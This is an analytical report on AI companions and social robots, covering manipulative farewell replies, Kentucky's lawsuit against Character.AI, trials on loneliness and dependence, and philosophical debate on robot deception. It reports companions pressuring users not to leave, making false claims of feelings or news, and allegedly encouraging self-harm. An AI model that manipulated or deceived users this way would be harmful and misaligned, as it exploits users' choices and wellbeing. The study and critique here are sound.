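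In *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots* (2019), Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argue that a robot's cute design can be a dark pattern by itself, regardless of what the robot says. They give three reasons. Cuteness favours immediate pleasure over long-term decisions, such as whether to have a networked sensor in the house. It reduces users' conscious control over their responses. It also draws out feelings that the robot can then record as data.

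The paper is exploratory and reports no experiment, and its argument goes too far as a claim about cuteness in general. People who want a furry robotic seal want it to be cute, so its looks do not lead them to anything they would not otherwise choose. The argument is much stronger when the operator ties the cuteness to a request. If Bell drooped its head whenever Joseph refused access to the bedroom camera, the droop would pressure him as the shaming opt-out button does, but it would be harder to resent. A designer can keep the big eyes and round body and still have the robot respond cheerfully to a refusal.

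### Whether manipulation is wrong when nobody is harmed

Manipulation is influence that works on a person's thinking or feelings to serve someone else's aims over that person's considered interests. The victim usually loses something, but the loss may be very small. Suppose Joseph says goodnight at ten and Bell replies that there is one more thing. He stays for a minute and a half, hears a pleasant remark about ferries and goes to bed in a good mood. It isn't obvious that the operator has wronged him.

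On a view that counts only welfare, an operator does nothing wrong when its robot keeps a user talking for a few more pleasant minutes in the evening. Repeating this over a million evenings doesn't make it wrong, because the extra minutes are still pleasant. Someone who holds this view can object to the practice only by identifying a real harm, such as lost sleep.

Many philosophers think the wrong lies in the manipulation itself. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. On their account, it wrongs him by taking over a choice that was his to make, even if he ends up no worse off. Joseph had decided to go to bed, and the operator's software kept him up without giving him any reason to change his mind.

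The farewell experiments fit this account only in part. A companion that tells its user they may not leave is applying pressure openly, yet users still replied. One could call this crude pressure rather than manipulation, and say that many of the people who answered were resisting it. That seems right for those who wrote back in anger, but less so for those who apologised.

Michael Klenk's account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) suits companions better. He argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence gives the other person good reasons. They need not hide that influence or wish to do harm. This describes quite well an operator whose software keeps whichever farewell message gets a reply, such as a claim to have one more thing to say, and never checks whether the claim is true. It also explains why the same claim is innocent when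 it comes from a friend who stops you at the door because she has remembered some news.

Friends are often insincere when a guest leaves, too, but nobody calls a host who says "So soon?" a manipulator. Host and guest both know the convention, the guest can leave without answering, and the host earns nothing from the extra minutes. A companion that said "So soon?" and then let the user go would be doing nothing worse than the host.

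The case is harder when the influence is for the user's good. Bell might use the same false promise of news to keep Joseph in the kitchen until he has taken his pill. If Joseph does want to take the pill, this serves his considered interests and so is not manipulation under the definition above. But it still treats him as someone to be handled. If an honest reminder would work, there is no good reason for Bell to trick him.

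So manipulation can be wrong without harm, though a harmless case is usually a small wrong, and the size of the harm should decide how severely anyone responds to it. This distinction has limited use for an operator, because it chooses how its companions answer goodbyes for all users at once and can't limit a manipulative reply to the people it won't harm. The reply that delays Joseph by 90 seconds will also reach a student with an exam in the morning and someone who has been trying for weeks to use the app less. Once an operator knows that its companions do this, it can no longer use the excuse that nobody intended it.

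### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders, alleging that they put engagement first. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first a state has brought over harm from a chatbot. The claims that follow are the state's allegations.

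Coleman alleges that the characters entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". According to the complaint, the company creates new characters to follow demand and market trends, and uses chat content and session data for personalisation and to make money. The complaint also alleges that the company told the public the product was safe while its filters and age checks were failing. The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that the state has also asked the court to bar the company from further deceptive or unfair practices.

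Coleman's office blacked out many details in January and filed an unredacted version in October. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports on the conversations cited in the filing. The state dates them to 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their looks and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged someone who was thinking of self-harm. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age.

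Character.AI did not immediately comment on the October filing. In a January statement quoted by LegalReader, it had said that it was reviewing the allegations and that users' safety and wellbeing were its "highest priority". It pointed out that it had gone further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in the United States. Google, which licensed the company's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders, says it had no part in developing the products. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October and could not, although one reporter's attempt is weak evidence of what happened in 2025.

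Some of the company's changes work against its interest in long sessions. In October 2024 it introduced a notice that appears after an hour on the platform. In March 2025 it began to offer parents a weekly report of how long their child had spent with each character. The state replies that children could avoid the report by changing an email address and get past the new age limit by entering a false birthday. It also objects that the report leaves out what the characters talked about. Parents therefore couldn't tell from the report how the conversations were affecting their child.

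The alleged conversations are disturbing, but they are better evidence of failed safeguards than of a business that put engagement first. A chatbot that insults a user and tells him it doesn't care is unlikely to keep him coming back. Weak filters and a hurried launch could explain those messages just as well, and the complaint quotes one founder as wanting to "launch as fast as we can". To prove that the company put engagement first, the state would need evidence that it made choices for that reason, such as rejecting a safeguard because it would have shortened sessions. The insults and the pleas not to leave may be different failures, and a filter that caught every mention of self-harm would still not stop a companion from begging a child not to log off.

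## What sustained use does to loneliness, attachment and dependence

Returning to a companion every day for a year is a more serious worry than lingering for a minute after saying goodbye, which does the user little harm. Some researchers report that companions make people less lonely, while others find that heavy users are lonelier and see less of other people. Comparing these results requires some idea of what counts as a bad outcome, because much of what people call dependence is harmless.

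### When dependence is bad

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes someone sad to part. Reliance means counting on something to do a job. A man can rely on his bank without feeling anything for it, and he can be attached to a late friend's coat that he never wears. In this report, dependence means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships, skills or activities.

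People also say they depend on glasses, carers and spouses. Glasses are hard to do without, but they don't displace anything people would want back. Someone who needs a carer to get out of bed cannot reduce that reliance, and the carer's help lets them do more. A marriage is hard to leave and takes up evenings that once went to friends, but few people object because a spouse gives a great deal in return and usually brings family and friends too.

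Dependence is bad when it pushes out something worth more to the person than what it provides, and the person can't easily cut back after noticing this. It is also riskier when the supplier profits from it, because a companion's operator can make the companion harder to leave.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly use "overreliance" to mean reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They argue that a limit based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

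Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, list six standard signs of a behavioural addiction: preoccupation, distress when stopping, conflict with the rest of life, relapse, a need for increasing amounts of the activity, and use of the activity to change one's mood. Someone newly in love shows at least three of these. Conflict and relapse are better evidence of a problem, because they show that the activity harms other parts of the person's life and that the person has failed to cut down. Shen and colleagues also cite critics who think there is too little evidence of real impairment to speak of chatbot addiction.

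Many of the questionnaires in this field measure something milder than harmful dependence, such as attachment. A person who agrees that she is sad when her conversations end has reported attachment, but she may not have given anything up for them. Few of the trials can show whether users have.

It matters why Joseph misses the Thursday card game. Bell may be filling an afternoon left empty by his bad knee, or Joseph may be losing his friends because the robot keeps him at home. He talks with Bell for 70 minutes a day in either case.

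### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence for a benefit is that people feel less lonely just after talking to a companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to a chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another person. It rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing. Watching YouTube made no clear difference.

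The chatbot therefore did about as well as a human, but the human was a stranger recruited online rather than a friend. The groups were also small, with 32 to 58 people each, partly because about half of the recruits failed a confusingly worded check question and were excluded. The results held when the researchers included them.

A larger study followed people for a week. Of those who finished, 314 had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day and 362 had only answered the loneliness questions. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, a small effect (d = 0.20). Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions themselves may have felt like a caring check-in. The decline was no faster among the chatbot users, so there is no sign that the relief from each conversation built up.

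A further experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why companion chatbots reduce loneliness. All the chatbots ran on the same language model with different instructions. The warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal, unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar had no effect. The companion seems to have helped mainly by making people feel heard. They rated it 71 out of 100 on this and the assistant 25. However, the assistant was instructed to withhold emotional responses, so it was colder than most chatbots people use.

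The benefit remained when the researchers asked another group about loneliness only after the conversation. They did this to check whether asking people beforehand had prompted them to report an improvement.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Testing whether such relief makes people less lonely over time requires a longer trial. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed alone on a screen, which makes the games a good comparison. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health, or relationships with family and friends.

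The one clear difference was that the Replika users expressed more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the players. The gap had closed by the third week. The chatbot may have encouraged people to seek each other out, or it may have left them wanting something it could not provide.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 players who replied to a follow-up (62%) had continued with the word games, while 14 of the 65 Replika users (22%) had continued with the chatbot. This is good evidence against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion gets hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who seek companions out, since these participants were paid to use one. Six of the 65 also said they were still using Replika. Critics worry about a minority like that, and an operator can profit from it.

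The trial found no difference in loneliness, but with about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. De Freitas and colleagues measured a smaller drop in loneliness straight after a conversation, so the trial could have missed an effect of that size.

Participants who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger effect on their social lives, usually a good one. But they scored no differently from other participants on a separate measure of social health. People with more signs of psychological vulnerability did not report larger effects than anyone else.

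### Turning the warmth up and down

Neither of these trials varied how hard the companion tried to form a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did so directly. (Hannah Rose Kirk, the lead author, also led the paper on socioaffective alignment.)

The team worked with Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. As such a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected pairs of replies, one of which sought a relationship through humour, displays of feeling, self-disclosure or claims of lived experience, while the other avoided it. They then trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the model's internal state and the second kind more likely when subtracted:

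*new state = old state + λ × steering vector*

The multiplier λ controlled how warm the model was. At +1 it was very warm and personal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions to be warm would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of them. In simulated tests, asking the steered model to change its manner had almost no effect.

The two trials had 3,534 participants. In the four-week trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The other 1,506 participants had a single session and answered questions a month later. Each trial randomly assigned which version people got, whether they discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People were not randomly assigned to a trial, so comparisons between the two trials are less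 reliable.

More warmth was better only up to a point. Ratings of how engaging the model was, attachment to it and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers described this with a curve of the form

*outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³*

in which *b* is positive and *c* and *d* are negative. With invented values of 6, −3 and −3, the outcome at λ = 0.5 is about 1.9 points above that of the ordinary model, while at λ = 1 the negative terms cancel the whole gain. The real peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5, because the trial tested only five settings. Even so, an operator who tuned a companion for appeal would probably settle on moderate warmth, and many already have. By the team's estimate, the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as the steered one at 0.28.

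### Liking it less and wanting it more

The most important result is how people's responses changed over the month. Psychologists distinguish liking something, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means being driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Signs of wanting, however, grew. Sadness when the week's conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used a warm version were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship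 in future.

People in the trial felt less understood each week, and the decline was steeper with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues use this finding to counter an innocent explanation of the results, that early excitement fades while the bond deepens, as in a good marriage. If that were so, they argue, people should feel better understood over time. This makes the comparison with a marriage unconvincing, though four weeks is not long for any relationship.

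The researchers also sorted individuals by how their liking and wanting had changed. Both rose in 45% of them. In another 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The increase was about one in every 11 when the warm version discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics. These results suggest a real risk, but they aren't diagnoses. Wanting was measured by a weekly rating of sadness, and people could score highly without giving anything up.

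After a month, emotional health did not differ measurably between people who used the warm versions and those who used the cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, did not differ clearly either. Unlike the word-game trial, this one was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

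At the end of the month, people who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who argued about politics, but no worse than people who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations took the place of something more useful but did no direct harm.

The most surprising result for companions that personalise is that memory made almost no difference to how much people liked the model or how attached they became, even though they clearly noticed when it remembered them. Even without memory, a warm version seemed more personalised than a cold one. The trial tested only stored summaries of past conversations. Memory may matter more to children or in a continuing story, since Hero, the storytelling robot, kept children's interest better when it remembered them. None of these trials tested a companion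 that reshapes its personality for one user, as Bell does.

### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

Much of the evidence behind the worry about heavy use comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Four of the paper's eleven authors came from OpenAI, which also supplied the chatbot. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

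People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Guingrich and Graziano describe these associations as small. The trial also did not assign people different amounts of use. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, which would produce the same association even if the chatbot had not caused the loneliness.

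On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable than they began it. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

Random assignment should have given firmer evidence about the effects of each kind of chatbot. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, the opposite of what many would expect from a more humanlike machine. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, with use rising from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing people with equal use therefore means comparing fairly keen typists with less keen talkers, which loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

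The trial's "heavy use" was also light by the standards of real companion users. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, less than half of Joseph's 70. The trial provides very little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen on their own to use Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start tended to still do so. More of them had also come to describe the chatbots as companions, so people can come to see a chatbot as a companion without having looked for one.

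Users who were more engaged at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers multiplied these two links to estimate how much of the association with well-being ran through human contact. For intensity of use, the first link was −0.17 and the second about 0.14:

*−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02*

On this estimate, a user who is one standard deviation more engaged than another has well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a difference far too small to notice in any one person.

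Chatbot use may not have caused the lower human contact or well-being. The researchers measured human contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose closest friends had moved away that year would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk to Character.AI more. Half of the six well-being questions also asked about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so the scores were bound to track human contact to some extent. The paper's subtitle, which has companionship predicting lower well-being "through lower human interaction", suggests a causal path that the data can't establish.

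The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left the recruitment platform. The heaviest users and the happiest people were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this as far as they could, but they couldn't determine what happened to the people who dropped out. The survey covers a year of real use, which none of the trials does. Its results make it reasonable to worry that use displaces human contact, but they don't establish how common or serious this is.

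Other surveys have the same difficulty. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a survey in which people with fewer friends and contacts offline were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and people who used one this way tended to have lower well-being. Having few friends could explain both the chatbot use and the lower well-being.

### Overreliance in conversations

Unlike surveys, transcripts show how people talk to their companions. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one of 14 behaviours related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%.

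The most common behaviour counted in the first figure was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy, and the next most common was telling it about one's private life. Neither meets the researchers' definition of overreliance. The behaviours that fit the definition best were rare. Five conversations contained a claim that only the AI could meet the user's needs, five contained a remark that the user had no need to talk to others, and one showed the user returning compulsively. Signs of relying on the AI for comfort were more common, appearing in 16 conversations.

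The behaviours were also concentrated in a few conversations, with five accounting for 61% of all the messages that showed any of them. A small group of users seems to relate to their companions quite differently from everyone else, and an average would hide that difference.

Some of the harms came from a companion's poor responses. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it replied by asking his name, which left him angry and more distressed. Another user was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The transcript can't show whether the companion had contributed to her loneliness or was the only comfort she had left.

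### Teenagers

The evidence on teenagers is more worrying to read and harder to weigh. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to be from people aged 13 to 17. One writer was giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends to use a companion almost every day. Another had a panic attack when they found the site down. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the writer knew wasn't real.

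Other posts described benefits. One user said that rehearsing romantic conversations had given them the courage to speak to a crush, and another said that trying out pronouns with a chatbot had helped them understand their gender. The same person could easily write both kinds of post in different months.

These accounts are good evidence that such things happen, but not of how often. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and people who use a companion without trouble rarely write about it. The posts also can't establish what came first, because a teenager who is already sleeping badly and avoiding school may turn to a chatbot for company at night.

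Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and distinguished three kinds. Some writers were hooked on role-play, some on a companion, and others on asking questions and following up the answers. Only those hooked on a companion had the problem that most people imagine. A limit on displays of affection would do little for someone who stays up until four in the morning writing an adventure story.

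### Paro and ElliQ

Paro, a robotic seal, has better evidence behind it than most companions. *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) followed 40 care-home residents in New Zealand for 12 weeks. Those who spent time with Paro became less lonely than those who did the usual activities.

A much larger Australian trial suggests that part of the benefit comes from having something soft to hold. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) assigned 28 care facilities, with 415 residents who had dementia, to Paro for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks, a Paro with its robotic features turned off, or usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. In video recordings, residents showed more pleasure and less agitation with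 Paro than with usual care, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

De Freitas and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets, although some other studies of older adults were more promising.

People do become attached to Paro. In one reported case, a resident would not go to sleep without it. By the standard set out above, this is attachment and strong reliance, and it may be no worse than a child's need for a particular blanket. She loses nothing by holding the seal at night, and no operator earns more if she holds it for longer. Her reliance would become a problem if the home had one Paro for twenty residents, or if the staff stopped sitting with her because she had it. Both problems depend on how the home is run, so a study of the robot alone would miss them.

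The best-known result for ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, comes from the New York State Office for the Aging, which had arranged to place it in more than 800 homes for free. In 2023 the office announced a "95% reduction in loneliness". This probably means that 95% of the users surveyed felt some improvement, since it is very unlikely that their loneliness almost vanished. The office had no comparison group, and it had an interest in showing that its programme worked. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024) also reports favourable answers from users, but the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, the robot's maker, co-wrote it. Both results have some value because lonely people's own opinions matter, but people who have received a free robot and kept it are likely to speak well of it.

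### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are set side by side.

| Study | People | Use | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long study | 676 adults | 15 minutes a day | Answering questions only | Less lonely just after each chat |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Word games | No difference in loneliness |
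| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial | 2,028 adults | 5–10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions of the model | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | Lighter users | Heavier users lonelier |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | As much as they liked, for about a year | Less engaged users and quitters | More engaged users slightly worse off |

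The first three results are compatible, because someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be as lonely at the end of the month as at the start. The studies also compare different things. A trial of warm against cold chatbots can't show whether a person would be better off with no chatbot, and a comparison of heavy with light users can't separate the companion's effect from people's reasons for using it so much.

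The trials and the Character.AI research also differ in their users. Most people in the trials had not sought out a companion, and researchers paid them to use one for a few minutes a day. The Character.AI users had chosen theirs, and some had been talking to it for years. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects vary with age, patterns of use and attachment style (how a person tends to behave in close relationships). An hour with a companion could be the best part of the day for a housebound widower but make a fifteen-year-old lose sleep.

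An average can hide such differences. If one user in 20 lost a whole standard deviation of emotional health, a severe loss for that person, and the other 19 were unaffected, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. That is the largest decline within the four-week trial's margin of error. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but its average result cannot rule it out.

A more direct test would randomly assign heavy companion users to cut down for several months, then measure their sleep, friendships and mood. None of the studies here did this. The trial would be hard to run well because people who lose a companion sometimes grieve for it, and for the first few weeks that grief could make companion use look helpful even if it was harmful.

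## Whether a robot that acts as if it cares deceives its user

People can grieve for a robot companion that never cared about them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks such grief is a mistake, and that the company that sold the robot may have wronged its owner. Sparrow (2002) wrote *The March of the Robot Dogs* in response to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which about 90,000 people had bought. Sony marketed Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely older people.

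### The argument from false belief

Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robot pets feel nothing.
2. The main comforts of owning a pet, such as being loved and being missed, come only to someone who believes, at least unconsciously, that the pet has feelings.
3. Anyone who gets these comforts from a robot is therefore mistaken about it.
4. People owe it to themselves to see the world accurately, at least when a mistake would lead them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
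5. It is therefore wrong to make or sell a robot in order to produce this mistake, or when the mistake is foreseeable.

He does not object to robots as toys, and thinks an older relative might enjoy one as she would a television or a spinning top. He blames the makers much more than the owners, whom he considers foolish rather than unethical.

Sparrow accepts that his argument would not apply to a robot with a real personality. Some people now wonder whether language models have any experiences. Even if they did, they might not have the experiences they describe, and Bell's claim to have lain awake thinking about the harbour would still be false.

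The second premise is the weakest. Some of the comfort doesn't depend on what users believe about the robot. Sparrow himself expects that warm artificial fur could relax people as a real animal does, and the Australian trial of Paro, the robotic seal, suggested that part of Paro's benefit comes from having something soft to hold. When people say they love a robot while knowing what it is, Sparrow infers that they must be subconsciously mistaken. This claim is hard to disprove because he treats the affection itself as proof of the mistake.

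Sparrow calls the duty to see the world accurately a weak one, and he grants that some self-deception does people good. To argue for the duty, he imagines bedridden grandparents in a drab nursing home whose virtual reality machine convinces them that they are dancing and skiing. He says few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents were willing. But that machine replaces a whole life, whereas residents in the Australian trial had Paro only for short sessions, so the comparison is more convincing for companions that take up more of the day.

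Sparrow's argument also depends heavily on the word "worthless." He thinks a robot deserves only the feelings one might have for a car or an antique settee, so loving one adds nothing to a life. Someone who thinks feeling less lonely is good in itself will disagree, and may think it justifies a small mistake.

The conclusion about makers is the strongest. If a user is mistaken about whether the robot cares, a company that foresaw the mistake and profited from it bears some of the blame, whatever duties the user has to himself.

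Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, apply the argument to the care of older people and call robot companionship "akin to deception". They also object that a robot has no needs of its own. Designers try to imitate such needs with robots that sulk when neglected, but companies also advertise robots as less demanding than animals, and owners can always turn them off. Sparrow and Sparrow held that no robot of the time could keep a normal adult interested for more than a few hours. Companions that people use for years have since overcome that practical obstacle, but the objection about needs still stands.

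### Danaher's three kinds of deception

John Danaher, who defended robot friendship, thinks the critics conflate several things. In *Robot Betrayal*, he says a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and this serves some further end, its own or someone else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

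| Kind | What the signal misrepresents | Danaher's example or a typical one | A case with Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the world outside the robot | A medical robot misleads a patient into unnecessary treatment | Bell promises news about the ferries when there is none |
| Superficial state | A capacity or feeling that the robot lacks | A robot cries or says it is worried | Bell says it lay awake |
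| Hidden state | A capacity or function that the robot has but conceals | A robot looks away while a hidden camera records | Bell sounds concerned while its software picks whatever prolongs the conversation |

Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the outside world by the same rules as human lies. But he argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. As in his defence of friendship, he reasons that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. A single cue, such as painted eyes, doesn't show that a robot can see, but one could also check whether its gaze follows people and whether it can describe their clothes. If all the cues are consistent and complete, Danaher thinks we should treat the capacity as real for ethical purposes.

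He answers the objection that a robot has no brain by pointing out that some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave much like anyone else. Nobody doubts their feelings. The example shows that examining the brain is a poor test of whether a person has feelings, but it gives little reason to think a chatbot has them. Software trained on human writing would talk convincingly about worry whether or not it felt any, so its words are weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person.

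Danaher reserves his strongest criticism for hidden state deception, which he regards as betrayal when it undermines a close relationship. His account of betrayal comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts "thin" relations, such as a sale, with "thick" ones, such as friendship. Thick relations are held together by a shared history, a sense of belonging and shared meaning, and they bring duties of loyalty that a sale does not. For Margalit, betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what the relationship meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does.

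Danaher thinks that some relationships between users and companions are thick, because companies market companions as friends and users build up a history with them. The maker can't excuse the robot by saying that its loyalty belongs to the maker, who is an outsider to the relationship. Danaher suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome man whose letters another man has written.

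The charge of betrayal seems right, but Danaher makes it depend on his most disputed claim, that a robot's friendly behaviour is not itself fake. He says we can explain the special harm only if we accept this claim, though he mentions a simpler explanation as an alternative. Lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty without being their friends, because the clients have to trust them. An operator that invites people to confide in its product could owe them loyalty for the same reason, even if the robot is not their friend.

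People's reactions in one study fit Danaher's view of hidden states but not his view of superficial ones. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes the study, led by Andres Rosero, which gave people an example of each kind of deception. They disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor. But they also disapproved more of a shop robot that pretended to be in pain than of a care robot that lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease to spare her distress. The robots also deceived people for different purposes, so the kindness of the lie to the patient may explain part of the gap.

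### Deception that nobody intended

Many philosophers say that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. On this view, the robot seal Paro deceives nobody, since its makers never meant people to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that we should look at the person deceived instead. For example, birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible, even though the viceroy does not intend to deceive them.

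The butterfly is a good comparison for a companion trained to keep users engaged. Birds were more likely to eat the viceroys that looked least like monarchs, so the resemblance spread. If Bell's software keeps the kinds of reply that Joseph answers, and he answers claims about sleepless nights, those claims will become more common too, even if nobody at the operator thought of them. A definition of deception that required intention would excuse the operator of any companion that learned its false claims by itself.

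Sharkey and Sharkey judge such deception by its effects and don't consider all of it wrong. A show robot that amuses a crowd, for example, is harmless. But they worry that people who think a robot cares about them may neglect other people, or confide in it without realising who else can use what they say. They also worry that people who overrate a robot's understanding may give it work it can't do, such as minding a child, where it might have to judge whether the child wants scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster. People other than the user can be deceived too. An older woman's relatives may visit her less because they believe her robot keeps her company, even if she isn't deceived herself. The Sharkeys argue that developers and sellers share the blame for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen.

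Judging deception by its effects gives better guidance than Sparrow's approach. It lets us accept Paro for a distressed resident but object when staff use the robot as a reason to leave her alone. But it relies on evidence about harm, which is incomplete. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots found no average difference in emotional health, so someone who considers only effects has little ground so far to object to chatbots as warm as those tested. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also judges deception by its effects on the recipient, but argues that the long-term effects deserve more attention. If false signals from robots gradually made people trust each other less, a four-week trial would not detect it.

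### Whether users are only playing along

Many users would deny being deceived, because they know that the companion only acts as if it cares. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic, where the magician and the audience create the illusion together. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, uses theories about our feelings for fictional characters to reject the charge that affection for a robot pet is sentimental. A reader can cry over Anna Karenina's death without secretly believing she existed. If so, a man can be fond of a robot without secretly believing it is fond of him, and Sparrow's second premise is false.

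This is a good defence for people who know that they are watching a performance and can walk away from it. Some people with dementia can't tell that it is a performance. Care homes sometimes give residents baby dolls to comfort them and prompt memories, and Sharkey and Sharkey report that many come to believe the doll is a real baby. Some try to feed it, and some give up their own beds so that it can sleep. Because these residents are not pretending, only the comfort it gives them can justify the doll. Sparrow's duty doesn't apply to them, since people can't owe it to themselves to see what illness prevents them from seeing. Carers have to judge whether the doll calms a resident, and if she gives up her bed for it, they have to take it away or find it a cot.

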